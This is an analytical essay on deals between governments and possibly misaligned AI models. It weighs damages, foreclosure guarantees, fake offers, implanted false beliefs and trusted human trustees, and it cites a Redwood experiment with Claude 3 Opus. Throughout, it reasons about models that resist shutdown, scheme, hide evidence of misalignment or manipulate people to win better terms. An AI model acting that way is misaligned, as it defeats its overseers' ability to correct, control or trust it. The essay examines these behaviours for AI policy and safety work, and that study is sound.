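If the courts stay open, the model that values money should accept even if it is sure the government will break its promise, because a lawsuit still gets it 80 percent. If Congress may close the courts, that model should accept only if the chance of a broken promise is below about 67 percent. The model that values not being deleted gets nothing from damages, so it should refuse if that chance is above 40 percent.

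That model is also at risk for longer, because the government pays the $50 million once but has to refrain from deleting the weights every year for twenty years. A 2 percent chance of deletion each year adds up to 33 percent over that time, and a 5 percent chance adds up to 64 percent. Handing over the evidence may also raise the risk. Salib told a journalist, in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, that an AI that reveals its misalignment invites its developers to modify it or keep it out of use.

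The *Taxonomy* notes that the government can partly make up for doubt by offering more. If a model thinks a promise has a 50 percent chance of being kept and expects nothing from the courts, the government would have to promise $100 million to make the offer worth $50 million. At some point the deal costs more than the evidence is worth. It is also unclear how the government could increase an offer not to delete something.

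Many systems might fall between these two cases. In Salib and Goldstein's model, an AI resists shutdown because shutdown would stop it from achieving its goal. They imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers, which might accept deletion if the compensation paid for other computers to find more primes than it could have found itself.

Nobody knows which kind of system the government would be dealing with. In an experiment that Transformer describes, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, the chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving them. In some versions, they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers paid. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to take its objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's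 model welfare work. One experiment with small sums is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that $50 million would be persuasive.

### Making a broken promise less likely

Since damages do little for a model that fears deletion, the government would have to convince it that deletion is unlikely. States face a similar problem when they promise not to attack each other. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could persuade its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It could tie its hands by making a broken promise more damaging to itself, for example by promising in public. It could also take steps that make such an attack very difficult or impossible, which Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees.

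A clause that makes the government pay $20 million if it deletes the model is a way of tying the government's hands. Patell and Guest identify two problems with such measures. A cost that is large today may be trivial once the gains from breaking the promise have grown, and $20 million is already tiny in the federal budget. Officials may also leave office or change their minds. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, and voters would probably be even more forgiving of a broken promise to an AI.

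If the government promises not to delete a model, the nearest thing to a foreclosure guarantee is a copy of the model's weights held outside the government. That copy would make the promise much more believable, but the government could no longer delete the model if it turned out to be dangerous, so it might reasonably refuse.

Patell and Guest add that a promise need only reassure a rival enough to keep it from attacking. In the table, lowering the chance of a broken promise from 45 to 35 percent would change the decision of the model that fears deletion, but lowering it from 20 to 10 percent would not.

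### Can the AI check that the promise is real?

All of these calculations assume that the model knows the guarantee exists, but a company could show its model a contract that it never signed. Mikhail Samin raised this problem in a comment on *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Cleo Nardo's scheme for contracts with people whom an AI trusts. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* describes AIs as very vulnerable when they try to work out what is true, because humans control so much of what reaches them.

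Developers also have a motive to make fake offers, which are an easy way to find out whether a model is misaligned. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, told Transformer that this will make AIs "quite wary" of accepting. Developers often test models in invented scenarios without telling them, so a model has good reason to suspect that a genuine offer is another test.

The *Taxonomy* is more hopeful about capable systems. If nothing a model sees is real, its choices hardly matter, so it may as well act as though the world is roughly what it seems. A model that does AI research would also know how hard particular kinds of evidence are to fake. But the essay concedes that current models have no source of information that their developers can't tamper with. Researchers can already implant plausible false beliefs fairly well by training a model on tens of thousands of invented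 documents.

A federal guarantee would be harder for a developer to fake than a private contract, because the developer would have to invent or alter congressional debates, news reports and legal commentary about the statute, and do so consistently. The model would still have to check that the official who signed the agreement had the authority to do so, and it couldn't call the Commerce Department to confirm this.

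Developers could also earn some trust by being honest. Lukas Finnveden of Redwood Research and two collaborators propose that AI companies attach an "honest" tag to real situations, including real offers, and compensate AIs they have deceived in safety tests. The tag would work only if companies never used it falsely, even when a lie would be useful.

### Courts or people?

Another commenter on Nardo's post, Raphael Roche, thinks an AI would have good reason to doubt that human judges applying human law would treat it fairly. Nardo's scheme partly avoids this problem because a human holds the contract and brings the suit. The judge would still know whom the money was for, but courts have ruled for unpopular claimants before, including the thrifts. The case law also gives an AI reasons for doubt, since the last thrift waited a long time for its money and the retirees in *Schism* lost.

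Nardo now thinks that most of the credibility will come from particular people who keep their promises, and much less from legal or cryptographic mechanisms. These people's records appear throughout the text that models train on, in ways that are hard to fake. Nardo lists sixteen people whom AIs might trust, many of them AI researchers or philosophers. Another commenter expected only three to five of them to be able to do the whole job, which could include judging when it is safe to pay.

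Whether Nardo is right about a federal guarantee depends on when the government pays. A trustworthy trustee can convince the model that the trust will spend the money as agreed, but can't make a future Treasury pay. Until the money arrives, the model mainly depends on the statute and the courts. If the government pays in 2027, the model then mainly has to trust the trustees, and Nardo's view is close to correct.

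### Should the government want to be believed?

Some critics think such promises would do more harm the better they worked. Stephen Fowler, also commenting on Nardo's post, argues that the promises give an intelligent system more ways to manipulate society and make blackmail more credible. He doesn't want prominent researchers to feel obligated to a non-human entity, and worries that the rewards will go to the models that are best at pleading their case. He also expects a culture of bargaining to lead individual researchers to negotiate on their own.

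A statute could deal with part of this by saying which officials may make offers and for what, so that a deal made by anyone else would not bind the United States. Salib and Goldstein would say that a model with no peaceful way to get anything it wants is more likely to use force. But a statute wouldn't resolve the worry about manipulation, since a persuasive model could lobby for a better offer through people who sympathise with it. The government could limit that by deciding what to offer before it knows which model will come forward.

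Payment can also encourage the behaviour it is meant to expose. Transformer gives the example of a developer that offers $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming. A model could respond by scheming more and keeping the evidence. The government could reduce this risk by paying a single fixed sum and only for conduct before the date of the offer, though models that expected another offer would still have some reason to save evidence.
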